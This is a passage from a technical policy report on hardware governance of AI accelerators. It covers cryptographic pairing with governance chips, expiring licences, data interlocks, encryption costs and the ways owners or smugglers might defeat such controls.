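Message 3 makes the authentication mutual. A simpler design could omit it, so that the accelerator checks the governance chip but the governance chip accepts any accelerator. That might be enough for enforcement, because the accelerator would stop if G52 were missing, but an inspector who queried G52 would learn nothing about A17.

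The reverse check, in which only the governance chip checks the accelerator, suits retrofitted governance chips. Nobody can add new fuses to an accelerator already in service, or a circuit that stops it when the governance chip is missing. But some accelerators have certified identities, and a retrofitted governance chip could require a fresh signature from its accelerator before responding to an inspector. Governance cards in a warehouse of dummy servers would then have no accelerators to report, and the inspector would discover the substitution. The missing accelerators would still work normally for whoever had them.

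Mutual authentication would both stop the accelerator and alert the inspector. It would take longer to introduce because it requires changes to the accelerator, which only its designer could make.

### How often to check

If the chips authenticate each other only at start-up, an owner could let G52 authenticate once, then disconnect it and leave the server running. DeepSeek's V3 training run took 56 days, and an accelerator that ran throughout without a restart would be checked only once.

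Message 4 closes this gap. The accelerator might send a new counter value every second and stop if the correct code did not come back. These checks would add little overhead, because computing a code with a session key takes far less work than producing a signature. False alarms are a larger problem. In a cluster of 16,000 accelerators, one check per second is about 1.4 billion checks a day. If one check in a billion failed by accident, the cluster would average more than one false stop a day, and a single stopped accelerator can interrupt a whole training run. O'Gara and colleagues have the same concern about enclosures that react to tampering, because even a low rate of false alerts per chip could disrupt a cluster of thousands. A designer would probably let the accelerator miss several replies before it stopped.

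The accelerator could also authenticate the governance chip at random times. O'Gara and colleagues suggest occasional random authentication challenges between accelerators as a less secure alternative to encrypting all the traffic between them. One challenge an hour on average would come to about 1,344 in 56 days. The owner could not safely disconnect the governance chip between challenges without knowing when the next one was due. However, the accelerator might run for an hour or more before it detected the loss.

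Petrie and Aarne describe a similar key exchange between governance chips in different servers. Each sender would share one session key with all its recipients, because AI workloads often send the same data to many accelerators. Anyone who compromised one recipient could then forge messages from the sender. To limit this, they suggest that the sender occasionally sign a fingerprint of its past traffic with its private key. In a pair, only two chips hold the session key, but occasional signatures would still help if someone extracted the session key without obtaining the private key.

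### Locked until paired

The protections described so far begin when the pairing station writes the fuses. Before then, pairing protects an accelerator only if it does no useful work while its fuses are blank.

The accelerator is safer if it is locked by default, so that blank fuses mean no partner is acceptable. If the factory instead had to blow a "partner required" fuse during pairing, any accelerator diverted before then would work without restrictions. Petrie's off-switch is also locked by default. Circuits throughout the accelerator would hold an allowance of operations that starts at zero whenever the power comes on, and only a signed licence could increase it.

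Locking alone is not enough, because an interceptor might write the fingerprint of their own false governance chip to a locked accelerator's fuses. The accelerator should therefore accept a fingerprint only with a pairing order, such as "A17 may work with G52", signed by an organisation with the right to pair chips (the pairing authority). To check the signature, it needs the authority's public key. Petrie would build such keys into the circuit, since someone could misconfigure fuses after manufacture, by accident or on purpose. The masks would therefore contain the key and the default lock. The partner's fingerprint would go in the fuses, because it differs between accelerators and every die made from the same masks has the same circuit.

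A default lock conflicts with factory testing. The factory must check that an accelerator works before paying to package it or selling it, but the governance chip may not arrive until later, and a retrofitted one arrives after the final test.

The easiest solution is a test mode that the factory disables with a fuse once testing is finished. This recreates the original problem, because an accelerator taken before then is unlocked, and a dishonest tester could leave the mode enabled.

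A restricted test mode would be safer. The accelerator could run built-in test patterns and report only whether it passed, without accepting outside programs. This could work well for wafer testing, when the dies have no high-bandwidth memory and could not run a large model anyway. The final test is harder to restrict, because the manufacturer wants to see how the complete accelerator performs under realistic loads.

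For that test, the factory could use short licences or plug in a temporary governance chip that belongs to the test equipment. Under Petrie's design, any unused allowance would disappear when the tester switched off the power, so a stolen accelerator would be locked. But every restart would need a new nonce and licence, which would slow the production line. The factory would also need equipment that can issue licences, and whoever controlled it could unlock stolen accelerators. Limiting the number of licences and keeping a record outside the factory would make such misuse easier to notice.

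### Repair and re-pairing

If the pairing is permanent and G52 breaks, the owner can no longer use A17, even though nothing is wrong with it. Ansari describes flexHEG's governance chip as a single point of failure, and in a permanent pair an inexpensive component could disable one of the most expensive parts of the server. O'Gara and colleagues see a similar problem in proposals that allow only a fixed set of accelerators to communicate. They note that accelerators and network equipment in large clusters fail often enough to need periodic replacement, and leave open whether anyone can update the set securely.

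One solution would be to give each accelerator space to record several governance chips. Four slots, each with a 256-bit fingerprint and one bit to cancel it, would take 1,028 fuse bits. When a technician replaced G52 with G81, A17 would produce a nonce and the pairing authority would sign an order to cancel G52 and accept G81. A17 would check the order, blow the cancellation fuse for G52 and only then write the new fingerprint. The nonce would prevent anyone from using the order again or on another accelerator. A data centre without an internet connection could receive the order on a storage device, one of the emergency routes that Petrie suggests for licences.

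A17 should also confirm that the cancellation worked. Petrie warns that antifuses need an unusually high voltage, and an attacker may be able to disable the source of that voltage. If the accelerator assumed that G52's fuse had blown when it had not, both governance chips would be valid partners.

Repair also gives owners a chance to cheat. Suppose an owner falsely reports A17 as scrap and asks the authority to pair G52 with another accelerator, A30. If G52 still accepted A17, the owner would have a working accelerator that no longer appeared in the records. The authority should therefore cancel A17's record in G52 before adding A30, and add A17 to a list of revoked accelerators. Ideally it would also require the owner to return A17.

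A revocation list helps only if someone checks it. An inspector can do so before accepting an attestation, but an accelerator in an unknown location will not receive the update. Petrie notes that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to an accelerator that is shielded and disconnected from the internet. Expiring certificates would force the owner to contact the authority periodically, but an accelerator can enforce an expiry date only if it has a clock or counter that the owner cannot reset.

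Repair technicians may also need debugging access, which lets them inspect or change what a chip is doing. A governance chip that is being debugged should not be able to pass as a normal one. Microsoft set a similar requirement when it commissioned *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023), a review of an open-source security processor. Certificates issued during debugging were not supposed to lead back to the identity the manufacturer had signed. In the illustrative protocol, A17 would therefore reject G52 until the technician has finished.

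The most serious risk is that someone steals the private key the authority uses to authorise re-pairing. The thief could sign orders for thousands of accelerators in minutes, whereas a physical attack has to succeed on each one. Petrie proposes three protections for licence keys that would also suit pairing keys: storing them in tamper-resistant hardware, requiring several independent parties to approve each use, and using different keys for different batches of accelerators. If signing required any three of five parties, a thief would need to compromise three, and the authority could still work after losing two. The keys also need backups, because permanently losing all of them would make future repairs impossible.

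Splitting approval between two organisations would also help. If A17 required both an order from the pairing authority and a certificate from the governance chip's manufacturer, neither organisation could approve a false chip alone. This would offer little protection against a state that controlled both.

### Standards and products

Manufacturers could take most of these messages from the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry association DMTF that components in a computer use to authenticate each other and report their firmware. DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025) lists authentication and firmware measurement in version 1.0, and mutual authentication and secure sessions in 1.1. A one-way check at start-up could therefore use version 1.0, while the full illustrative protocol would need 1.1 or later. Version 1.2 supports installing certificates, which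 would be useful for provisioning.

Version 1.4.0 of SPDM replaced 1.3.0 in May 2025, according to DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), and is the newest version supported by *libspdm*, DMTF's reference software. PQShield, which sells post-quantum security technology, describes it in *Post-quantum security in platform management* as the first version with quantum-resistant methods for both authentication and key exchange. The SPDM specifications became an international standard in February 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*, 2026). Older versions remain in use, and DMTF released an update to version 1.2 in October 2025. Paired chips should therefore reject versions below a set minimum, so that an attacker cannot make them use one with weaker protection.

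SPDM lets two components identify themselves. The accelerator's designer would still have to add the fuses that restrict accelerator A17 to governance chip G52, and the lock that stops A17 from working without G52.

DICE, a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, would strengthen the firmware check. A chip that uses DICE has its own secret. Before running the first layer of replaceable firmware, it combines this secret with a fingerprint of that firmware to derive a new secret, and it can repeat this for each further layer. If someone alters the firmware, the keys derived from these secrets change and no longer match their certificates, so a false measurement alone would not pass the accelerator's check. Legitimate updates also change these keys, so A17's fuses should contain the fingerprint of a key that stays the same through updates, and G52 should use that key to certify the others.

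Caliptra, the processor that Kisliakov and colleagues examined, implements DICE. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) describes it as a security block that designers can build into data-centre chips, including GPUs. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project in 2022, and CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1 of the hardware design in October 2025. Microsoft reports broad adoption since the first release, but it is a founder. A company's membership in the project also does not establish that a particular accelerator contains the block. Some problems that pairing would face are still under discussion. CHIPS Alliance lists talks on secure key distribution, attestation for whole packages and certificate renewal at an industry summit in October 2026.

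The 2023 assessment shows how a valid signature can accompany false information. Kisliakov and colleagues found that a malicious component elsewhere on the chip could interfere during start-up, so that Caliptra verified a clean copy of the firmware but loaded a malicious one. The developers had fixed all the reported flaws by mid-October 2023. The assessors also criticised letting another component load Caliptra's firmware, because Caliptra then cannot reliably measure the component that ran first. A governance chip that depended on the accelerator to load its firmware would have the same weakness.

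The assessors also warned that voltage glitches and similar interference while a chip reads its fuses might change the value it receives. For a paired accelerator, one wrong bit could turn "locked" into "unlocked". Besides repeated reads, they recommended storing important values as patterns of several bits, so that a single changed bit has no effect.

Apple has sold devices with cryptographically paired components for years. In iPhones with a fingerprint sensor, the sensor shares a factory-set key with the Secure Enclave, a security processor inside the main chip, and they use it to set up an encrypted session. A replacement sensor cannot supply fingerprints until an authorised repair process pairs it with the phone. Until then, the phone still works and asks for a passcode. An accelerator with a similar fallback would run without governance, so Apple's example supports the feasibility of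 the cryptography and the repair process, but not of disabling an accelerator that isn't paired with its governance chip.

Current accelerators have some of the necessary parts. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft on protecting AI models from the most capable states. It calls for accelerators with a built-in identity, secure key storage and attestation, and reports that existing products fall short of its full requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell, for instance, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected environment in the server's main processor rather than on the accelerator. The draft also notes that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, which is a serious omission if the accelerator's owner is the adversary.

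### Stolen and copied keys

Cryptographically pairing the governance chip with the accelerator makes the damage from a theft depend on who has the keys rather than who has the hardware.

| Stolen key | What the thief could do | Accelerators affected |
|---|---|---|
| G52's private key | Build a copy of G52 that passes every check | Those paired with G52 |
| A17's private key | Put a stand-in for A17 in a dummy server | A17 only |
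| A factory's copies of injected private keys | Build copies of any chip on file | Every pair that includes one of those chips |
| The governance chip manufacturer's certificate key | Certify false governance chips | New or re-paired ones, if the thief also has a pairing order |
| The pairing authority's key | Pair any accelerator that trusts the key, including stolen ones | Up to an entire batch or product line |

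Researchers have published physical attacks on separate security chips, so a designer should expect a capable attacker to extract some device keys eventually. If every chip generated its own key, an attacker who wanted two thousand accelerators would have to repeat the extraction for each governance chip, though several accelerators might share one. If the factory had injected the keys and kept copies, the attacker could get all the keys they needed in a single theft.

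A copy of G52 would be especially hard to detect because it could report approved firmware and an acceptable workload, and A17's fuses would accept it. O'Gara and colleagues describe the same weakness in proposals to verify an accelerator's location, where an owner could copy the private key to another chip and have that chip answer from the permitted place. An inspector might notice two devices with the same identity, but only if the original G52 was still in use and the two either answered at about the same time or gave conflicting reports.

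A stolen certificate key is less harmful to existing pairs because a false chip with a new key would not match the fuses. The chip could still deceive an inspector who checked only its certificate. A list of public keys compiled during manufacture would expose it, because its key would be missing. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factory publish its own list so that anyone can compare them. A thief inside the factory would then have to add the false key to every list.

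### A genuine partner in the wrong place

Even if every key is secure, a correct response to a cryptographic challenge proves only that the genuine partner chip is reachable. An interceptor could leave the governance chip in a warehouse, move the accelerator to another country and forward their messages over the internet. The governance chip could then correctly report to an inspector that the accelerator had responded. Mutual authentication would not prevent this, because the interceptor could forward the messages without reading or changing them.

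A strict time limit on replies could reveal that a partner is far away. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip to a partner 1,000 kilometres away would add at least 10 milliseconds compared with one on the same board. The limit should apply to the short session codes, since the time needed for a full signature could hide part of the delay. O'Gara and colleagues describe a similar method in which servers at known locations time an accelerator's replies to estimate where it is. But a time limit cannot distinguish a governance chip that is connected as intended from one on a longer cable in the same rack.

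Pairing does not prevent someone from bypassing the governance chip. The two chips would continue to exchange correct codes while the training data travelled over a second network connection. To prevent this, the accelerator must also depend on the governance chip for something it needs to operate, such as its data path.

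## Making an accelerator useless without its governance chip

Pairing lets an accelerator detect that its governance chip is missing, but detection alone does not stop it from computing. The designer must also give the governance chip control over something the accelerator needs, such as permission to start, the firmware, the data path or a licence that needs regular renewal. The table compares these forms of dependence.

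| Form of dependence | What enforces it | Where the enforcement sits | What a separated accelerator could still do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up lock | A circuit that waits for the governance chip's approval | In the accelerator, where it loads its firmware | Nothing once it has lost power, but normal work until then | In use for checking firmware, proposed for governance |
| Encrypted firmware or calibration data | The lack of information the accelerator needs | In the governance chip, which holds the key | Nothing, until someone obtains a decrypted copy | Proposed |
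| Expiring licence | A meter and a circuit that halts the accelerator | In the accelerator, or in a governance chip it cannot run without | Normal work until its licences run out | Proposed for AI accelerators, in use for some functions of Intel chips |
| Interlock | Control of the accelerator's data | On the die, in a chiplet, in memory or in the network card | Any work whose data avoids the interlock | Proposed |

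### Start-up locks

Nvidia's H100 already depends on another chip to start. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, quotes the product brief, which describes a separate security device, called CEC, that checks the GPU's firmware before the GPU can start from it. The check is meant to keep out altered or outdated firmware, but a governance chip could take over the same role, and an accelerator without its governance chip would then never start.

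The accelerator should start only after it receives a signed reply from its own governance chip, because an interceptor could imitate a plain electrical "go" signal. The circuit that acts on the reply also has to be inside the accelerator, because an interceptor could remove a circuit on the board by replacing the board.

A start-up lock works well against interception in the supply chain because servers are shipped switched off. To work against an owner who keeps the power on, the lock also needs the repeated checks used in pairing, and a missed check must halt the accelerator.

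### Encrypted firmware and shared secrets

An attacker might bypass a lock, so the designer could instead make the accelerator depend on the governance chip for its firmware. The board would store an encrypted copy of the firmware, and only the governance chip would have the key. Each time the accelerator starts, the governance chip would authenticate it, decrypt the firmware and send the firmware over their encrypted session.

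Petrie and Aarne discuss a similar idea for secure enclosures, in which breaking the enclosure would destroy the decryption key. The encrypted data could be the firmware or the accelerator's tuned coefficients, which are settings it needs to work properly. They warn that this may not stop a sophisticated adversary, because obtaining the firmware once would be enough to unlock every device. One rogue employee of the accelerator's manufacturer could leak it.

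Encrypting each copy with a different key would not help, because every key would protect the same firmware. A signature check would not help either, because the leaked firmware has a valid signature from the manufacturer.

The protected secret has to differ between accelerators. Suppose an interceptor has 2,000 accelerators and needs a week at a laboratory workbench to extract the secret from one of them. If all the accelerators share the same secret, the interceptor is finished after that week. If each has its own, a team with ten workbenches needs 200 weeks, or almost four years. Petrie recommends unique secrets for this reason in his off-switch design.

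Tuned coefficients could serve as device-specific secrets if they differed enough between accelerators. However, anyone who obtained the manufacturer's procedure for finding them could work out the coefficients for every stolen accelerator. An accelerator might also run acceptably, if more slowly, on another unit's settings, so the designer would have to test this before relying on the coefficients. As with injected keys, the factory should not keep a list of the coefficients.

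Petrie's main design stores only a public key in the accelerator, so there is no secret to extract. This works for a lock or a licence, where the accelerator only has to check a signature, but not for encrypted firmware, because decryption requires a secret. Whoever holds the matching private key would also become a more valuable target.

### Expiring licences

An expiring licence limits how much work an accelerator can do before someone has to approve more. In Petrie's 2024 design, the licence is a small file signed by a regulator. It names one accelerator and contains a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's operations. The accelerator checks the signature, confirms that the licence names it and rejects the licence if its number is not higher than the last one used. It then adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the accelerator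 runs. When the meter reaches zero, the accelerator halts until it has a new licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last a little under six days at two billion cycles a second. Repeating DeepSeek's 56-day run would require ten licences for each of its 2,048 accelerators, or 20,480 in all. A smuggler would have to obtain them with false applications.

The licence comes from a distant authority, so it does not by itself make the accelerator depend on its governance chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest linking the licence to the chip by having the authority renew it only after auditors receive evidence that past work followed the rules. If only the governance chip can sign that evidence, an accelerator without one gets no renewal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a related defence against smuggling. A processor on the chip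 would need continuing signed approval, which the issuer could withhold from a diverted batch.

In flexHEG, the governance chip could check the licence and stop the accelerator when the licence expires. But if the accelerator can run without the governance chip, anyone who removes the chip no longer needs a licence. The meter and the halting circuit should therefore be in the accelerator, or the accelerator should depend on the governance chip in some other way.

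A separated accelerator would also keep working until its current licence expired. Petrie and Aarne give three months as an example renewal period. An interceptor who took 2,048 accelerators with fresh three-month licences could finish a run like DeepSeek's with about a month to spare. With the six-day licence, the interceptor would complete roughly a tenth of the run. Accelerators taken before they received their first licence would not work at all.

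Owners could extend this period by saving licences instead of using them. Petrie proposes that regulators ask for an attestation that an accelerator has used its old licences before they issue more. If a licence's allowance is counted in clock cycles, an idle accelerator uses none of it. Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports as a partial remedy. A real-time clock would also count idle time, but only if the owner could not reset it.

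Shorter licences reduce what a thief can do but create more work for honest owners, especially in data centres with no internet connection. Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, which are links that physically carry data in only one direction. Licences could then arrive often without creating a route for model weights to leave.

Some commercial chips already use licences. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which sells licences that unlock certain functions of a chip. Intel's product is weak evidence that licences would withstand a state, because a state that defeats an AI licence might gain a training cluster, while a customer who defeats Intel's system gains a feature they could have bought.

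### The interlock and its positions

An interlock would make the accelerator depend on the governance chip for its data. Petrie and Aarne propose making the interlock the only way for data and instructions to enter the accelerator, so that the governance chip could monitor the flow and stop it. The governance chip would not have to rely on the accelerator behaving correctly or be designed around its internals, so engineers could adapt the interlock to a new accelerator more quickly.

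Petrie and Aarne list four possible positions for the interlock: a circuit block on the accelerator's die, a chiplet beside it, part of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), or a separate component that relays network traffic. The closer the interlock is to the processor, the more data it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory, far more than it can send over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs, or PCIe, the standard link to the server's processor and the wider network.

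An interlock on the die could cover all of these connections, and an interceptor could not unplug it. But it would compete for space near the processor and memory, where the layout affects how quickly data arrives. A chiplet has similar space constraints, and it controls only the connections that the designer routes through it. An attacker could still send data over any of the accelerator's external links that bypass the chiplet.

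An interlock in the HBM would control data that almost every workload needs. Current HBM can do little or no programmable computing, although Petrie and Aarne report that major memory manufacturers are trying to add this ability. The interlock would also have to handle the highest data rate, and an accelerator that accepted ordinary memory would work without it.

The network interface controller, the main chip on a network card, is the easiest position to retrofit. Petrie and Aarne's model is Amazon's Nitro system, which uses network cards as a security boundary between customers' virtual machines. Nitro is in use for cloud security, not for governing accelerators. Large cloud companies have their own network hardware and encryption, and Petrie and Aarne think replacing these with flexHEG versions would probably be possible but costly.

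The interlock must be able to block data, wherever it sits. Petrie and Aarne describe an easier version that only reads a buffer, a small store through which the data passes. This would help with verification, but the data would keep flowing if someone removed the part that reads the buffer.

A retrofitted network card has a similar weakness, because an existing accelerator would work equally well with an ordinary card. The governance cards could still protect their own network. In one version of Petrie and Aarne's protocol, each governance chip requests permission from an outside authority to send data to a list of destinations, then gives only the approved ones the key to decrypt the data. A stolen accelerator with an ordinary card could not join that network, but someone who stole two thousand accelerators could fit them with ordinary cards and connect them in a separate network.

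### Work inside one rack

Even a governance card that nobody has removed would miss the data that the 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack exchange over NVLink.

One rack is enough to run a large model. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, they would occupy 671 gigabytes, or less than 10 gigabytes on each of the rack's 72 GPUs. Users' questions and the model's answers are tiny by comparison, and they could enter and leave through the separate front-end network, which connects the servers to the internet and to storage. Almost none of this traffic would pass through an interlock on the cards between racks.

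Training a leading model in one rack would be much slower. DeepSeek's run took 114,688 accelerator-days. A rack of 72 accelerators would need about 4.4 years to do the same work at the same speed per accelerator, or almost a year and a half at three times that speed. The 54 days of Llama 3 training that Meta described would take 33 years at the original speed and 11 at three times that speed. A smaller job with 1% of DeepSeek's computation, such as further training of an existing model, would take only 16 days at the original speed.

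The network card therefore covers large training runs much better than it covers the use or modification of finished models. That may be acceptable for an agreement that limits only large training runs, but it would not be enough for one that also restricts what people do with existing models.

An adversary could also try to combine several racks without using the governed cards. O'Gara and colleagues describe sending data through PCIe and the server's main processor instead of over the direct links. This would probably slow training, and they suggest adding delay to PCIe to discourage the workaround. However, software also uses PCIe for ordinary work, so the delay might affect permitted tasks.

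Another attack would use a few compromised devices as bridges between supposedly separate clusters. Each cluster would train a copy of the same model on different data, and the bridges would pass on the averaged gradients (the corrections that training makes to the model's parameters). O'Gara and colleagues point out that this could cost far less than compromising every accelerator.

The amount of data would not rule this out. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of corrections for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model would occupy 810 gigabytes. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 network card can process 800 gigabits, or 100 gigabytes, per second, so one card could send the set in about eight seconds. If the clusters exchanged corrections every ten minutes, the transfer would take less than 2% of the time. It is less certain that a leading model would train well with such infrequent exchanges, but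 researchers are developing decentralised methods that need less communication.

Interlocks could make bridges harder to use by delaying data from unexplained sources. Petrie and Aarne think even a delay of a few seconds might hamper attempts to combine clusters in parallel. At the full speed of the ConnectX-8, a five-second delay would require buffering 500 gigabytes. The delay would also be less effective against methods that communicate only every few minutes.

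To cover the work inside a rack, the interlock would have to control NVLink, either at the accelerators or in the rack's switches. It would then have to handle about seven times as much data as an H100's PCIe connection carries.

### The cost of encrypting the traffic

Encryption would help the interlock to control data that leaves the protected hardware. If an attacker diverted the data to another cable, the recipient could not read it without the governance chip's keys.

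Petrie and Aarne estimate how much computation an H100 would need to use AES-256, a widely used cipher, in a mode called GCM that also detects changes to the data. The cipher processes data in 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations per byte. Checking for changes adds about 25, for a total of 75. They compare this with the H100's capacity of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple integer operations per second.

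For NVLink, 900 × 10⁹ bytes per second times 75 gives 6.75 × 10¹³ operations per second, which is about 3% of 1.98 × 10¹⁵. The same calculation applies to the other connections.

| Traffic to encrypt | Data rate | Operations per second | Share of an H100's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 9.6 × 10¹² | About 0.5% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 6.75 × 10¹³ | About 3% |
| Memory | 3 TB/s | 2.25 × 10¹⁴ | About 11% |

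Petrie and Aarne's printed formula for PCIe mistakenly repeats the memory's data rate, but their result of 0.5% is consistent with the correct figure of 128 gigabytes per second.

These are order-of-magnitude estimates. An accelerator's arithmetic units are built for multiplying matrices and might encrypt less efficiently than the calculation assumes. A dedicated circuit might do much better. Petrie and Aarne use the percentages as a rough guide to the extra computing power, energy or board space needed.

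The figures are still useful for comparing positions. Petrie and Aarne suggest, as a rough guess, that a cost increase of 1–2% would normally be a significant burden. That threshold rises to 5% if regulations require the system and 20% if it has high-level support. If the percentages translated directly into cost, encrypting PCIe traffic would be acceptable in most circumstances, while encrypting NVLink traffic might need a legal requirement. Encrypting all memory traffic would need strong political or corporate backing.

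The governance chip could not do much of this encryption in software. With 1/192 of an H100's capacity, the proportion that Petrie and Aarne propose for Blackwell, it could perform about 1.03 × 10¹³ operations per second, barely enough to encrypt the PCIe traffic alone. Dedicated circuits would have to do the encryption, with the governance chip controlling their keys. These circuits can do most of the cipher's computation before the data arrives, so they need not add much delay.

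Some of the encryption circuits already exist. The H100 can encrypt its PCIe traffic, although its implementation adds delay. O'Gara and colleagues expect NVLink to need its own circuits. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia had suggested by April 2025 that encrypting NVLink might be possible on Blackwell, but had not published details. The ConnectX-8 also has encryption hardware. Estimated by the same method, encrypting its 100 gigabytes per second would take about 0.4% of an H100's capacity. Newer accelerators move more data but also compute faster, so the percentages rise only if data rates grow faster than computing power.

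Companies that want to protect their models also want this hardware. The March 2026 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for encryption of all traffic between accelerators that handle the most sensitive models. A governance scheme could use the same circuits, but the keys would have to be controlled differently. A company protecting its own model can safely decide which of its accelerators receive a key, but the governance chip has to make that decision if the owner is the adversary.

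If full encryption added too much overhead, the governance chips could check the authenticity of randomly chosen blocks of data. In Petrie and Aarne's version, every block appears to have an authentication code, but only some of the codes are real, and an attacker cannot tell which. If the recipient checked one block in 100, an attacker who altered ten blocks would have a 90% chance of avoiding detection, but one who altered 500 would have less than a 1% chance. These checks would expose large-scale tampering with little overhead, but they would not make a separated accelerator useless, because the data would remain readable without a key.

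### When the governance chip fails

Every form of dependence that stops a stolen accelerator can also stop a legitimate one whose governance chip has broken. Suppose 16,000 accelerators each have their own governance chip, and 1% of the chips fail each year. About 24 would fail in 54 days, which would have added about 5% to the interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run. That seems tolerable if replacements are quick. If technicians had to wait a week for permission to pair each new chip, the failures would be much more disruptive.

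If four accelerators shared a governance chip, the cluster would need 4,000 governance chips and have about six failures in 54 days. Each failure would stop four accelerators instead of one, but losing even one can interrupt a large training run, so fewer failures might be preferable. But an attacker who copied one governance chip's key could unlock four accelerators.

A spare governance chip for each accelerator would let work continue while a technician replaced a broken one. The accelerator would have to accept either chip, and the spare would cost more and give attackers a second key to target.

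A grace period would be cheaper. The accelerator could run for 24 hours after losing contact with its governance chip, which would give a technician time to replace the chip. But if every restart began a new grace period, a thief could restart the accelerator once a day and continue from a saved copy of the model. So the accelerator would need to allow only a few grace periods and record each one in memory that the owner cannot reset, such as one-time fuses.

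Licences face the same conflict when the connection to the authority fails. Petrie recommends licences that last long enough, perhaps several days, for the owner to restore communication or use another channel. Unlike a broken governance chip, a failure at the authority could affect every accelerator at once, so the authority's service needs to be particularly reliable if licences are short.

Slowing the accelerator down would be less disruptive than stopping it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* allows for either a shutdown or a severe slowdown when a licence expires. Suppose accelerators without a valid governance chip ran at 10% of normal speed. An interceptor with 2,048 of them would need 560 days to repeat DeepSeek's 56-day run, or 20,480 accelerators to finish in 56 days. This would seriously hinder training, but the slowed accelerators could still run a trained model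 for a small number of users.

An accelerator's dependence on its governance chip also exposes the owner to attack, because someone who could make the governance chips fail on command could shut down a rival's data centre without touching its accelerators. Petrie and Aarne mention sabotage triggered by a signal or timer as a risk in international use. A state would have good reason to reject a governance chip that its own engineers could not inspect, even if it protected well against theft.

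## Building the governance function into the accelerator chip

An accelerator that won't work without its governance chip needs its own lock, meter or halting circuit, which only the accelerator's designer can add. If the designer has to change the die anyway, the whole governance function could be built into it. Nobody sells such an accelerator yet. Its main advantage for supply-chain security is that nobody could divert accelerators before the governance function was added. In the other layouts, diverting them at that stage is the easiest way to separate accelerators from their governance chips.

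### One set of masks

When the governance circuit and the accelerator's arithmetic units share a die, the same masks carry the patterns for both, so the factory prints them together. The factory therefore never holds an accelerator that still needs its governance circuit added.

A thief who stole 40 wafers with 60 dies each would have up to 2,400 accelerators once someone packaged the dies with memory, more than DeepSeek used for V3. If the governance chip is a separate part, those accelerators would be unrestricted. If the function is built into the die, each would contain the governance circuit. Making dies without it would require a second version of the design and a second set of masks, which a freight company or a warehouse manager could not produce. The thief would need accomplices at the designer or the factory, so the design files and masks become the things to protect.

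The argument covers only designs that contain the circuit. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. A customer that hides its identity this way could submit an accelerator design with no governance circuit, and the factory would manufacture it as submitted. Factories would therefore have to check every large accelerator design before making its masks, which is practical only while few factories can make such chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues for keeping the chip supply chain concentrated, partly because fewer facilities would need monitoring.

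A shared die guarantees only that the governance circuit is present. Some dies will have a manufacturing defect in that circuit, and a dishonest tester could look for them. The designer has to ensure that a broken circuit leaves the accelerator locked, even though this means throwing away some dies whose arithmetic units work.

### A separate chiplet

If the governance function is in a separate chiplet, the packaging company could still leave it out or fit an imitation, and it could hide a large theft by slightly overstating its failure rate. If 2% of packages normally fail and the company reports 3%, it can divert 2,048 accelerators out of about 205,000.

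The chiplet still has practical advantages. One design could serve several types of accelerator, and its maker could correct a flaw in the next batch without changing the accelerator's masks.

The designer could keep these advantages by putting a small lock on the accelerator's die and leaving the rest of the governance function in the chiplet. The lock would accept only a paired chiplet, so a package without one would be useless. No one in the packaging plant could leave out the lock, because it would be made with the same masks as the rest of the die. But the accelerator's designer would still have to cooperate, which removes much of the reason for choosing a separate part.

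### Firmware on controllers already in the chip

The fastest way to put a governance function on the die is to use processors that are already there. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 control processors on each GPU. They use RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. Petrie and Aarne report that some of them run the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the server's main processor and has access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. This access could let it observe the accelerator's work more directly than most other components can.

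Petrie's 2024 proposal for offline licensing would use firmware on the chip to check licences, count clock cycles and halt the accelerator. The firmware would also contain the regulator's public key, and the manufacturer's signature on the firmware would stop anyone from replacing that key. The proposal relies on secure boot throughout, because an attacker who could load different firmware would escape all of these controls.

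The accelerator also needs memory that the owner cannot rewrite, to record which licences it has used. Petrie suggests unused one-time fuses, but thinks there may be only tens or hundreds of spare bits. With 100 bits and one bit for each licence, Petrie's example licences of just under six days would last about 19 months. For a service life of five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days. Frequent restarts would make the shortage worse, because the accelerator loses the rest of its current allowance whenever the power goes off. If there is too little secure memory, the accelerator could instead generate a random request each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it.

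Unlike a change to the chip's masks, a firmware update can add the governance function to accelerators already in service, but the owner has to install it. The old firmware still has a valid signature, so the owner can reinstall it until the minimum version number stored in the accelerator is raised. Petrie proposes that regulators ask owners for an attestation of the new minimum, and that governments that cannot compel the update make it a condition of future purchases.

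Accelerators stolen before the update would keep their old firmware. If someone finds a flaw in a signed release, accelerators stolen later can also stay on the flawed version, because a smuggler never has to install the correction. New accelerators are safer because the factory can load the licensing firmware and raise the minimum firmware version they accept before shipping them.

Petrie accepts that physical attacks could defeat the design, but argues that they may require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of accelerators. These obstacles may be enough to stop an ordinary smuggler, but a state that had found a reliable method could easily afford the equipment.

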